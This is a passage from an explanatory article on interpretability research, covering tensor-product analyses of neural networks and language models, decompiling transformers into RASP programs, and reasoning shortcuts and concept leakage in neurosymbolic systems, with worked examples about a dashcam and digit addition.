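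4. For new lists, compute the vector from the equation and give it to the original decoder in place of the encoder's vector.
5. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole list correctly. This share is the approximation accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten of these networks and compared five sets of roles. The best set gave each letter's position from both ends, so that Q in the example is "first from the left and fourth from the right". With these roles, approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten networks. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role also failed, so whether the equation fits depends on which roles the researcher proposes.

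Roles based on neighbouring letters, such as "between Q and Z", gave the equation 729 roles instead of 21 but always worked less well, so the number of roles does not explain the success of the two-ended positions. The equation with two-ended positions also closely approximated networks that copied or interleaved lists, across four network designs. Average approximation accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and design, and 97.3% in the other. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, the equation worked fairly well without positions.

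### From short lists to language models

A language model produces a vector for every token in every layer, so no single vector obviously represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding sentence from this vector. The decoder always reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly, and still did when they replaced the model's vectors with ones computed from an equation that used the roles subject, verb and object.

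When the sentences were more complicated, the decoder reconstructed 71% of them from the real vectors but 96% from the fitted ones, although it had trained only on real vectors. The real vectors came from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the proposed structure with some noise, which the equation removes. This is plausible, but it also points to a risk in using the equation to inspect a model. The equation computes its vector from the sentence itself, so that vector contains the whole sentence even when the model has lost part of it.

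These experiments also don't show whether a language model itself relies on the structure, because a separate decoder read the representations. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b perform six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers, for every token after the fixed instructions, and let it write the answer.

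Under the best equation, each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones, with roles designed for the task, such as "second letter in the list x". Replacing the vectors lowered average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points. The largest drop was in arithmetic, perhaps because the equation only adds up separate contributions. If GPT-OSS computes −6 × 3 while processing 7 + −6 × 3, its vectors may contain −18, but the equation has no term for a product of two numbers.

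The equation is explicit but long. For the Python task it has 3,771 roles, and McCoy and colleagues fitted separate vectors for each layer. They ran this analysis on only one language model, GPT-OSS, because it took more than 3,000 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs.

### Moving an adjective

If the equation is right, a researcher should be able to change one part of a sentence inside the network and leave the rest alone. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The aim is to move "polite" from the object to the subject, so that the answer becomes "The polite economists stop the tourists". The edit goes as follows:

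1. Take the fitted vectors for the filler "polite" and the roles "object adjective" and "subject adjective".
2. Subtract the contribution of "polite" as an object adjective and add its contribution as a subject adjective.
3. Do the same, with the appropriate roles, for every token and layer where the equation predicts a difference, since the vectors of other tokens also carry information about "polite".
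4. Let GPT-OSS write its answer from the edited vectors.

In a small invented example, the vector for "polite" might be (1, 2), with (1, 0) for "object adjective" and (0, 1) for "subject adjective". The old contribution is then a table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the new one has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). The edit adds the new table minus the old one, which has rows (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). W converts this difference into a change spread over the 2,880 numbers of a GPT-OSS vector, so no single number stands for "polite" or for its position.

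Edits that moved adjectives in this way produced the intended sentence 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the vectors of the word they wanted to edit. This usually worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's own vectors, and to spread information about its place in the sentence across many tokens. Someone who inspects only one token's vector could identify the word correctly but misjudge its role.

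An edit that appears to change grammar might only change word order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves to the object, while in the second it moves from the object to the phrase after it. If the edits changed only word order, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. For this type of pair, in the present-tense task, the matching edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, the swapped edits still worked 39% and 61% of the time. Word order evidently plays a role there too, so a label such as "subject adjective" describes only part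 of what the edit changes.

### Testing unseen pairs

The equation can fit a network well even if the network does not bind fillers to roles. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the fillers can all be perpendicular to one another, and so can the roles. Each filler-role pair then has its own cell in the table, and W can map that cell to any vector. The equation then works as a lookup table, in which the vector for "A in first place" can be unrelated to the vector for "A in second place".

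McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For example, the lists they used for fitting never had A in first place. They then tested the equation on lists that contained n of the missing pairs. Without systematic binding, the best anyone could do is to put the letters with familiar positions in place and guess the order of the other n. The chance of guessing correctly is

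1/n!

Suppose the letters A, C and D are in new positions in the list A M C D Q W. Three letters have 3! = 6 possible orders, so guessing their order succeeds one time in six. With four letters in new positions, guessing succeeds one time in 24.

Nearly all the networks did much better than this, including GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where accuracy on problems with two unseen pairs was 43% in the runs that McCoy and colleagues used to choose settings. Guessing would give 50%. So although arithmetic passes the substitution and editing tests, it does not show systematic binding.

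The successes often depended on adding a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In similar runs on the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The result still holds because the penalty makes a lookup table less likely but contains no information about the missing pairs, so that information must have come from regularities in the network's vectors.

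The researchers also tried the test on a network without systematic binding, whose encoder gave each pair of letter and position its own random vector. The network copied lists almost perfectly. The equation approximated the network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on unseen ones. High approximation accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network binds fillers to roles.

McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out only when fitting the equation, so the networks may have been trained on them. The test therefore doesn't show that a network can handle new combinations. Earlier studies found that networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in a new position. One explanation McCoy and colleagues suggest is that networks develop systematic codes only for combinations in their training data.

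### From "can be approximated by" to "uses"

Editing a network can also be misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. A researcher maps the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables, changes a variable, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, passed 100% of such tests on a task about choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The mapping produced these results, but a researcher would have credited the network.

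DISCOVER is much less exposed to this problem. The researcher fixes the roles in advance, W is linear, and unsuitable roles give poor results. The researchers also fitted the equation only to the network's vectors and did not train the edits to produce the desired answers, so their success is independent evidence.

Editing a network's vectors still can't show whether it binds roles to fillers or uses a separate code for each pair. For example, earlier researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found 192 directions in its vectors, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) read the board with a tensor product, using squares as roles and states as fillers. The tensor product identified the squares' states with 99%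 accuracy and needed 42% fewer parameters. But edits through the original directions changed the network's moves about as reliably as edits through the tensor product.

Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the network's vectors with sums of random vectors, using one random vector for each combination of square and state. Their method again reached 99% accuracy. The fitted square vectors were more informative than accuracy. For the real network, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% for the random control. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

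Successful edits show that a network's answers depend on the vectors that the equation describes, and success on unseen pairs shows that those vectors combine fillers and roles systematically. Five of GPT-OSS's tasks provide both kinds of evidence, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model uses something close to the proposed structure. McCoy and colleagues describe it as only approximately symbolic, partly because the edits failed about a tenth of the time.

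This conclusion does not show that GPT-OSS reasons by applying rules to symbols. McCoy and colleagues describe the vectors but not the computation that produces them. Their substitutions and edits act on all layers at once, so they do not test how one layer's vectors produce the next layer's.

The role names are also uncertain, because an equation with richer roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones. For example, an equation whose roles count positions from both ends can perfectly describe a network that counts only from the left, since the count from the right can have no effect on the result. An inspector who reads "fourth from the right" in that equation would be reading something the network does not represent. Holographic representations are also special cases of the equation, so a good fit does not show which binding method the network uses.

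### What DISCOVER and sparse autoencoders can find

The version of DISCOVER that McCoy and colleagues used can find only the fillers and roles that the experimenter proposes. If GPT-OSS also encoded whether a sentence sounded sarcastic, the equation would have no term for it. A 2020 version learned its own roles, but only for small recurrent networks. Sparse autoencoders don't require the experimenter to propose what to look for, which is a major advantage when looking for something unexpected in a model.

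Zhang and McCoy compared the two approaches. They fitted a tensor product equation to the vectors of short sentences and used it to build a sparse autoencoder with one entry for each pair, such as "actor as subject". They then measured how often an entry was more active for sentences that contained its pair than for sentences that did not. For ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence vectors, the figure was 99.8%, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the two were almost equal, at 94.9% and 94.1%. The comparison favours the equation, because the researchers specified the pairs in advance. The equation also describes how the pairs are related, since "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler vector.

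The equation also left out part of what the language models stored. It explained over 60% of the variation in the full-stop vectors of the three models Zhang and McCoy studied, compared with over 90% for models designed to produce sentence vectors. The sentences all followed one template, so the unexplained part may be larger for ordinary text. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but some may be information that affects what the model does.

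McCoy and colleagues point out that all their tasks are fully systematic, meaning that a simple program could do each of them perfectly. Most uses of language also depend on context and on shades of meaning that no known program captures. Nobody has yet shown that DISCOVER works for these uses, where an ordinary program could not simply replace the network.

### Extracting programs

Some researchers try to recover the computation as well as the stored structure. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions to attend to, "aggregate" averages information from those positions, and other operations transform each position separately. The translation proceeds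 as follows:

1. Rewrite every path through the transformer as a variable in a program. The program computes exactly what the network does if a linear operation can replace the network's normalization step, which rescales its vectors.
2. Remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output. This is essential, because the full program grows exponentially with the number of layers.
3. Replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple named operations where the output allows it, such as "attend to positions that hold the same token".
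4. Accept the program if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts only if the predictions agree at every position on which the network was trained.

One of the recovered programs finds the most common symbol in a list. For the input a b a a b, averaging over the positions gives 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the program outputs the one with the larger share. A person can understand the program immediately, and it works for lists of any length. Other recovered programs copy sequences or count brackets to check whether they match.

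An accepted program can still disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs. Like rules extracted from older networks, it may therefore not reproduce the mistake an engineer wants to explain.

The method often recovered short programs from networks that worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. It did not succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on more entangled mechanisms, so there may be no short program to find. This is a problem for inspection, because people particularly need to understand networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments also covered only small models on artificial tasks, with an older way of encoding positions than most current language models use.

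Researchers can also work in the other direction, compiling a RASP program into a transformer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of programs for this purpose, one with 121 programs and the other with 86. Since the program behind each compiled network is known, researchers can check whether an interpretation method recovers it. The paper also describes a way to avoid extraction by restricting training to weights that correspond to a valid program. The finished network can be printed as code, but it can learn only what such programs can express.

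## Checking that the symbols mean what their names say

DISCOVER looks for symbols in networks that nobody designed to hold them, so a researcher has to propose names for whatever it finds. In a hybrid system, the designer names the symbols before training. The designer of the dashcam system, for example, calls one output "red light", and the rule uses it under that name. But the training data usually label only the correct actions, so a network can learn to produce those actions while using the "red light" output to represent something else.

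This is a modern case of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. The problem is how a machine's symbols can have a meaning that does not depend on a person interpreting them. Harnad distinguished discrimination, which is giving different things different symbols, from identification, which is giving each thing the right symbol. A network that calls every horse "cat" and every cat "horse" can discriminate perfectly between the two animals, but it fails at identification because both labels are wrong.

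### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Suppose the dashcam network has swapped its two concepts, so that it reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The ordinary rule treats the two alike, and the car behaves perfectly. Then the manufacturer puts the same network into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
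|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go, correct | go, correct |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop, correct | stop, should go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop, correct | go, should stop |
| Both | both | stop, correct | stop, correct |

An accuracy test on the ordinary task would not have warned the manufacturer, because the car acted correctly in all four cases. But its explanations were wrong all along. When a pedestrian crossed, the log listed "red light" as the reason for stopping. That was false about the road but faithful to the computation, since the value of "red light" did produce the stop, and setting it to 0 would have made the car go.

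The swap would also undermine formal verification. A program could validly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be about stopping at red lights.

Marconato and colleagues call such a case a reasoning shortcut. They point out that shortcuts do no harm if people need only answers that are correct and follow the rules on familiar data. Shortcuts become harmful when someone interprets the concepts or reuses them under different rules.

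### Sixty readings of four digits

The ambiguity is easy to count in a small version of the digit-addition task with two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. A single network reads each image separately and may assign it any value from 0 to 9.

The first example requires the values of "4" and "5" to add up to 9, and ten pairs of values do. The second requires the values of "3" and "2" to add up to 5, and six pairs do. The choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 mappings fit the data, but only one is right. One of the wrong mappings gives "2" the value 4, "3" the value 1, "4" the value 3 and "5" the value 6.

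More pictures of the same sums would not help, because all 60 mappings would fit those too. New sums do help:

- Adding "4 and 3 make 7" links the two pairs. Once the network has a value for "3", the other three follow, and 6 mappings are left.
- Adding "4 and 4 make 8" as well forces "4" to be 4, which leaves only the intended mapping.

### Counting shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define reasoning shortcuts in terms of concepts alone, leaving out the pixels. Write g for the true concepts in an image and α(g) for the concepts the network reports, averaged over all images with true concepts g. Write β(c) for the answer that the rules derive from concepts c. A mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

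- α(g) differs from g for at least one g,
- some network in the class being trained can produce α, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

If each true combination always leads to one definite report, the number of shortcuts is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1, summed over all learnable α

The 1 subtracted at the end is the intended mapping.

In the dashcam example, the scene with neither a red light nor a pedestrian must map to itself, because no other combination means "go". Each of the three "stop" scenes can map to any of the three "stop" combinations, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. In general, M combinations with the same answer contribute a factor of M^M to the number of mappings. If the car also had to stop at stop signs, seven combinations would mean "stop", and there would be 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings.

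Switching from probabilistic to fuzzy logic does not remove any of these shortcuts. All the main types of inference layer agree with ordinary logic when every concept is definitely true or false, so they all have the same number of shortcuts.

### When right answers do guarantee right concepts

A count of zero is useful because of an identifiability theorem that Marconato and colleagues review. If there are no shortcuts of this definite kind, every system that fits the training distribution perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and an inference layer whose output becomes less certain when the network splits its probability between concepts with different answers. Probabilistic logic meets the second condition. For example, if the network gives a probability of 0.5 each to "red light only" and "nothing", then P(stop) is 0.5. Some fuzzy logics do not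 meet it, so they may allow additional shortcuts in which the network splits its probability between concepts.

A similar warning comes from learning theory. In 2024, Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues measured the complexity of a set of rules by how many concept combinations a label rules out on average. "Go" rules out three of the four dashcam combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if the two labels are equally common. If the average is below the maximum, which is 3 here, some network has no error on the labels but an arbitrarily large error on the concepts.

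Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) obtained a more encouraging result for the case where one network reads k separate inputs, as in digit addition. The result requires that when all k inputs show the same value, each possible value gives a different label. Addition meets this condition because 4 + 4 differs from 5 + 5, but "exactly one of the two is true" fails it because two zeros and two ones both give "false".

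When the condition holds, the concept error is at most of the order of

(label error)^(1/k)

Ignoring constant factors, a label error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% for two digits and 32% for four. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the concept error a designer will accept and k is the number of digits. Halving ε takes about 4 times as many examples with two digits and 16 times as many with four. The training data also has to include repeated digits. The first training set above had none, and 60 mappings fitted it.

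Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns to be solved for. They assume that each output should stand for exactly one concept. They prove that the rules can determine these meanings only if every swap of two concepts breaks a rule, but that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose the only rules are that green is followed by amber, amber by red and red by green. Swapping any two colours breaks the order, but a network could call green "amber", amber "red" and red "green" and still satisfy every rule.

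The complete test is a program that searches for any second solution. This search is hard in the worst case because deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting in probabilistic logic.

### Four causes

The counting formula depends on the rules, the training data, the training loss and the class of networks, and each can let shortcuts in.

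Rules cause shortcuts when different concepts lead to the same answer. If the dashcam labels distinguished all four scenes, for example by the code 2 × red light + pedestrian, no shortcut would be possible. Marra and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which a network receives three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0.

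Training data matter because a mapping has to give the right answer only on combinations that occur in them, as the digit example shows.

The loss determines which mappings count as successful. If the system must also redraw each image from the concept values it assigned, it can no longer give two digits the same value, and 36 of the 60 mappings remain.

A flexible network can learn more wrong mappings than a restricted one. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label records whether they differ. A network that reads both images together can learn 16 mappings from images to digits that always give the right label. If it has to read each image separately in the same way, it can learn only two, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

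### Diagnosis

A team can start looking for shortcuts before it trains anything. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of test tasks with a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task has. Listing all the mappings soon becomes impossible, since two yes-or-no concepts have 4⁴ = 256 mappings and three have 8⁸, or almost 17 million. The program instead writes each mapping as a table of zeros and ones, expresses the conditions on that table as a logical formula, and has a solver estimate the number of solutions. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes separate objects separately. A network that mixes them may have many more shortcuts than the estimate.

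After training, the procedure depends on whether anyone has labelled the concepts in some test images. With labels, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the F1 score of each concept, not only its accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian and the network never reports one, its accuracy on "pedestrian" is 95% but its F1 is 0.
2. Build a confusion matrix, with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each reported one. In the swapped network, images of pedestrians alone would all fall in the column "red light only".
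3. Measure collapse, which is the share of columns that stay empty. A network that reports "red light only" for every "stop" scene uses two of the four columns, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped network uses all four and scores 0, so low collapse does not rule out a shortcut.

A network may learn some concepts from the rules much better than others, so an average score over all concepts can hide one it learned badly. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits. A label of 0 proves that both digits are 0, while a label of 9 proves only that at least one is 9. But if all digits are equally common, only one pair in 100 has the label 0, while 19 in 100 have the label 9. The digit the network learns best therefore depends on how the team samples the data.

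A team that has no concept labels can train several networks from different starting points and compare the concepts they assign to the same images. If the networks all give the right answers but assign different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, since all the networks may have learned the same one.

The tasks in rsbench range from arithmetic and logic puzzles to driving. In BDD-OIA, its hardest real-image task, a model must decide which of four actions a car may take, based on 20 yes-or-no concepts such as red lights, green lights and pedestrians. The concepts have 1,048,576 combinations and the actions only 16, so many combinations must share an answer, even after excluding impossible ones such as a light that is both red and green. BDD-OIA would therefore have shortcuts even if the training data covered every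 possible scene.

### Remedies and what they cost

Marconato and colleagues summarize which remedies have prevented all shortcuts in experiments. The table shows those results alongside the number of mappings each remedy leaves in the two-example digit task. "Shape tasks" are Kandinsky and CLEVR, two sets of puzzles about coloured shapes.

| Remedy | Main cost | Mappings left, of 60 | Prevented all shortcuts? |
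|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label concepts | 1, with one label from each pair | Digits and shape tasks: yes. BDD-OIA: no |
| Prototypes | A few labelled images per concept | 1, with one digit from each pair | Digits and shape tasks: yes. BDD-OIA: no |
| Second task | Labels for that task | 15, 4 or 1, depending on the task | Digits: yes. Others: untested |
| Reconstruction | A second network that redraws the image | 36 | Digits: yes. Others: untested |
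| Abductive learning | A search for consistent concepts | No guaranteed reduction | Digits: yes. BDD-OIA: no. Shape tasks: untested |
| Entropy term | Almost nothing | No guaranteed reduction | BDD-OIA: no. Others: untested |
| Separate processing | Isolating each object | 60, since the task already assumes it | Kandinsky: no. Others: untested |

None of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts. The successes come from clean images of digits and shapes, so they are weak evidence that shortcuts can be prevented in street scenes.

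**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. In the digit task, labelling one image of a 4 fixes the values of both "4" and "5", and labelling a 3 fixes the rest. A flexible network that reads a whole scene at once can need many more labels, because it can fit the combinations people annotated and still be wrong on the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less human effort, but they sometimes fail to recognize basic visual concepts.

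A prototype is the average position, in the network's internal space, of a few labelled examples of a concept. The network assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. This can work as well as labelling every training image if the examples of each concept form a separate cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for pedestrians at night.

A second task helps if it treats the confused concepts differently. If the digit network also has to report whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 of the 60 mappings are left. If it has to give the product instead, four are left. Sums and products both ignore order, so the network can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, although Marconato and colleagues state that the two tasks together leave only the intended mapping. Requiring the sum, the product and the comparison does leave only that one.

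The ambulance example can serve as a second training task for the dashcam network. If the network trains on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, and the system receives as input whether there is an emergency, only four of the 27 mappings fit. All four report pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is also there, which doesn't affect the correct action under either rule. This requires collecting examples of emergencies labelled with the correct action.

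A designer can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a rule. With a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once, a picture of a pedestrian beside a green light can no longer count as showing a red light, provided the network recognizes the green one. No such rule is available for digit addition, because changing the rules would change the arithmetic.

Reconstruction stops a network from merging concepts but not from swapping them. It also requires the concepts to contain enough information to redraw the image, and twenty facts about a street are far too few unless another program first isolates the pedestrians and the lights. Contrastive learning, which is easier, trains the network to output the same concepts for slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images, but it has no formal guarantee.

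An **entropy term** rewards the network for using all concept combinations about equally often over a batch of images. This discourages the network from labelling everything a red light, but it doesn't prevent it from swapping two concepts. If pedestrians are rare, the term also pushes the network towards reporting too many.

**Separate processing** would remove every shortcut in the dashcam example if the "red light" output were computed only from the traffic light's part of the image and the "pedestrian" output only from the parts showing people. But that requires finding the lights and the people first, which is most of what the concepts were meant to do.

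If concepts are only swapped, a team can also rename them after training. In the digit task, this would repair the 36 mappings that give each digit its own value, but not the other 24, because a network that outputs the same value for two digits doesn't distinguish between them.

How the system connects its rules to the network also plays a critical part in reducing shortcuts, as Takemura and Inoue (2026) confirm experimentally in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix.

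For most teams with a small labelling budget, it makes sense to start with the concepts that a future rule might treat differently. For example, confusing a red light with a pedestrian can be fatal, but a mix-up with a stop sign rarely matters.

### Abductive learning

Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer to concepts that would explain it, then trains the network on those concepts. Suppose a picture has the label "stop", and the network gives probabilities of 0.4 for a red light and 0.1 for a pedestrian. Training then goes through these steps:

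1. Round the network's output to its best guess, "no red light, no pedestrian".
2. Apply the rule, which gives "go" and contradicts the label.
3. List the combinations that do give "stop": a red light, a pedestrian or both.
4. Choose the one closest to the network's output. A red light and a pedestrian each change one value, but the network finds a red light more probable, so the program picks that.
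5. Train the network to report a red light for this picture.

If the picture actually shows a pedestrian, step 5 teaches the network the wrong concept and makes the same mistake more likely on the next similar picture. The measure of closeness therefore matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues proved that treating all consistent combinations as equally close, rather than favouring the network's own guess, lowers the risk of a shortcut compared with other approaches, though it does not guarantee that the program will find the true concepts.

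### Networks that report their own doubt

When no practical remedy removes all the shortcuts, a system can at least flag which concepts to distrust. Ordinary systems don't, and they tend to assign very high confidence to badly grounded concepts, partly because of the independence assumption.

In the earlier example, a red shape was equally likely to be a traffic light or a pedestrian in a red coat. If a network assigns each concept the correct probability of 0.5, P(stop) is only 0.75, because treating the two as independent leaves a probability of 0.25 for "neither". For a picture labelled "stop", the loss is then −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29. A network that assigns probability 1 to a red light has a loss of 0 whether or not the picture contains one, so training favours certainty over the correct 0.5.

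Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most inference layers, a network that makes the independence assumption cannot represent its uncertainty between shortcuts. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of the field. Designers assume independence because it reduces the amount of computation needed.

A method called bears avoids the problem by using an ensemble of networks. Each network makes the independence assumption, but an extra term in the loss pushes the networks towards different concepts. For a picture of a pedestrian, one network may output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Both concepts lead to "stop", so the averaged prediction is still "stop", but the average gives each concept a value of only 0.5. If all the networks agree about green lights, "green light" keeps a value near 0 or 1. An inspector can see from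 these values that "green light" is better grounded than the other two. Ensembles of five to ten networks are enough in practice, but they take five to ten times as much computation to train.

NeSyDM needs only one network. It starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, so it can first predict whether there is a red light and then use that prediction when predicting whether there is a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats bears in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in how often its concepts are right on unfamiliar data.

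Both methods can reduce the labelling needed to remove a shortcut, though neither removes one by itself. A team can ask people to label only the concepts the system is most uncertain about. Choosing concepts this way worked better with bears than with a single ordinary network, whose uncertainty is often uninformative.

### Concept leakage

A concept can also pass every accuracy test and still carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this "concept leakage". Suppose a network outputs 0.95 for "red light" when there is a red light and a pedestrian, and 0.85 when there is only a red light. Both scores round to "yes", so the confusion matrix shows no errors. But a learned layer that uses the raw scores to decide whether to sound the horn can learn to sound it whenever the "red light" score exceeds 0.9, which means it is using that score to detect pedestrians.

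Leakage makes interventions misleading. An engineer who sets "red light" to 1 because the light is red would also set off the horn, even though no pedestrian is there. Leakage may also explain why, in one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. That model was trained with very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, and its final layer had learned to use the predicted scores rather than the facts they were named after.

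A simple test is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, but doesn't prove it, because rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. A more specific test is to take only images with a red light and check whether the "red light" score predicts the presence of a pedestrian. If it does, the score also contains information about pedestrians, though the final layer may not use it.

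A written rule limits what leaked information can do, because the rule cannot learn a special threshold at 0.9. When a system learns its final layer from data, as in a concept bottleneck model, the layer and the concepts can go wrong together, but the layer can also be wrong when the concepts are right. Suppose the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The layer could code even as 0 and odd as 1, then subtract the second digit's code from the first's. This gives the correct outputs for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 for the missing pair, even–odd. Labelling more concepts would not help, because the error is in the rule.

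### Learning concepts from complete rules

Rules can ground concepts with very few labels if they constrain the concepts tightly enough. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two simple video games. In the harder one, Two Rooms, an agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal without touching lava. The network takes a picture of a grid with 9 × 15 cells and outputs whether each cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall, lava, the button or the door, which makes 810 yes-or-no values per picture.

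Nobody labelled these values. The only labels for each recorded game were whether the agent reached the goal, whether it touched lava and whether the door opened. The researchers also supplied complete rules, such as "there is exactly one agent" and "if the agent moves right but stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall".

With 200 or more recorded games, the concepts had an average F1 of 1.00, and with 50 games it was still 0.98. Getting there took more than correct rules, as the results with 3,200 games show:

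| System | Average F1 of the concepts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 |
| NeSy-MM, an earlier system given the same rules and labels | 0.78 |
| Without the entropy term | 0.63 |
| Without blocking one direction of learning | 0.25 |
| With minimum and maximum in place of product operators | 0.18 |

Andreoni and colleagues let an "if … then" rule change only the network's belief in the "then" part. For example, if the agent tried to move right and stayed in place, then there is a wall. If a is the degree to which the "if" part holds and b is the degree to which there is a wall, the rule's truth value is 1 − a + ab. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the derivative is 1 with respect to b and −0.8 with respect to a. Without the restriction, training would raise the network's belief in the wall but lower its belief in the agent almost as strongly. A network that never detects an agent satisfies the rule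 everywhere.

Their entropy term also differs from the one used against shortcuts. It keeps individual values away from 0 and 1 early in training, so that they don't become fixed too soon, and it fades out halfway through.

Most of the failures without these measures were not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because a true shortcut has a perfect loss. In the simpler game, seven of ten runs without the entropy term learned to satisfy the rules, and all seven had perfect concepts. The other three got stuck before they satisfied the rules, which would show in the training loss.

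The researchers then changed the rules of Two Rooms. In the new version, once the agent has pressed the button, the door opens and closes at every step and crushes an agent standing in the doorway. They replaced the written rules for how the game changes from one step to the next, without retraining the network. The system solved 94.9% of the new games, while a purely neural system, which has no written rules to replace, solved 7.2%.

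These games suit the method unusually well because their rules are complete, nothing happens by chance, and a single picture shows everything that matters. Andreoni and colleagues warn that reasoning shortcuts may return when the knowledge is weaker. Marconato and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured these shortcuts on ROAD-R, a dataset of real street scenes.

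## Testing whether people understand the symbolic form

Even if every concept is correctly grounded, a readable rule is useful only if people interpret it correctly. Researchers often assume that they do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, interpretable or explainable. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none reported a test in which anyone other than the paper's own authors tried to interpret the formulas.

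### Would the robot always win?

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own with signal temporal logic (STL), which engineers use to restrict how a robot may move. Their rules used two operators:

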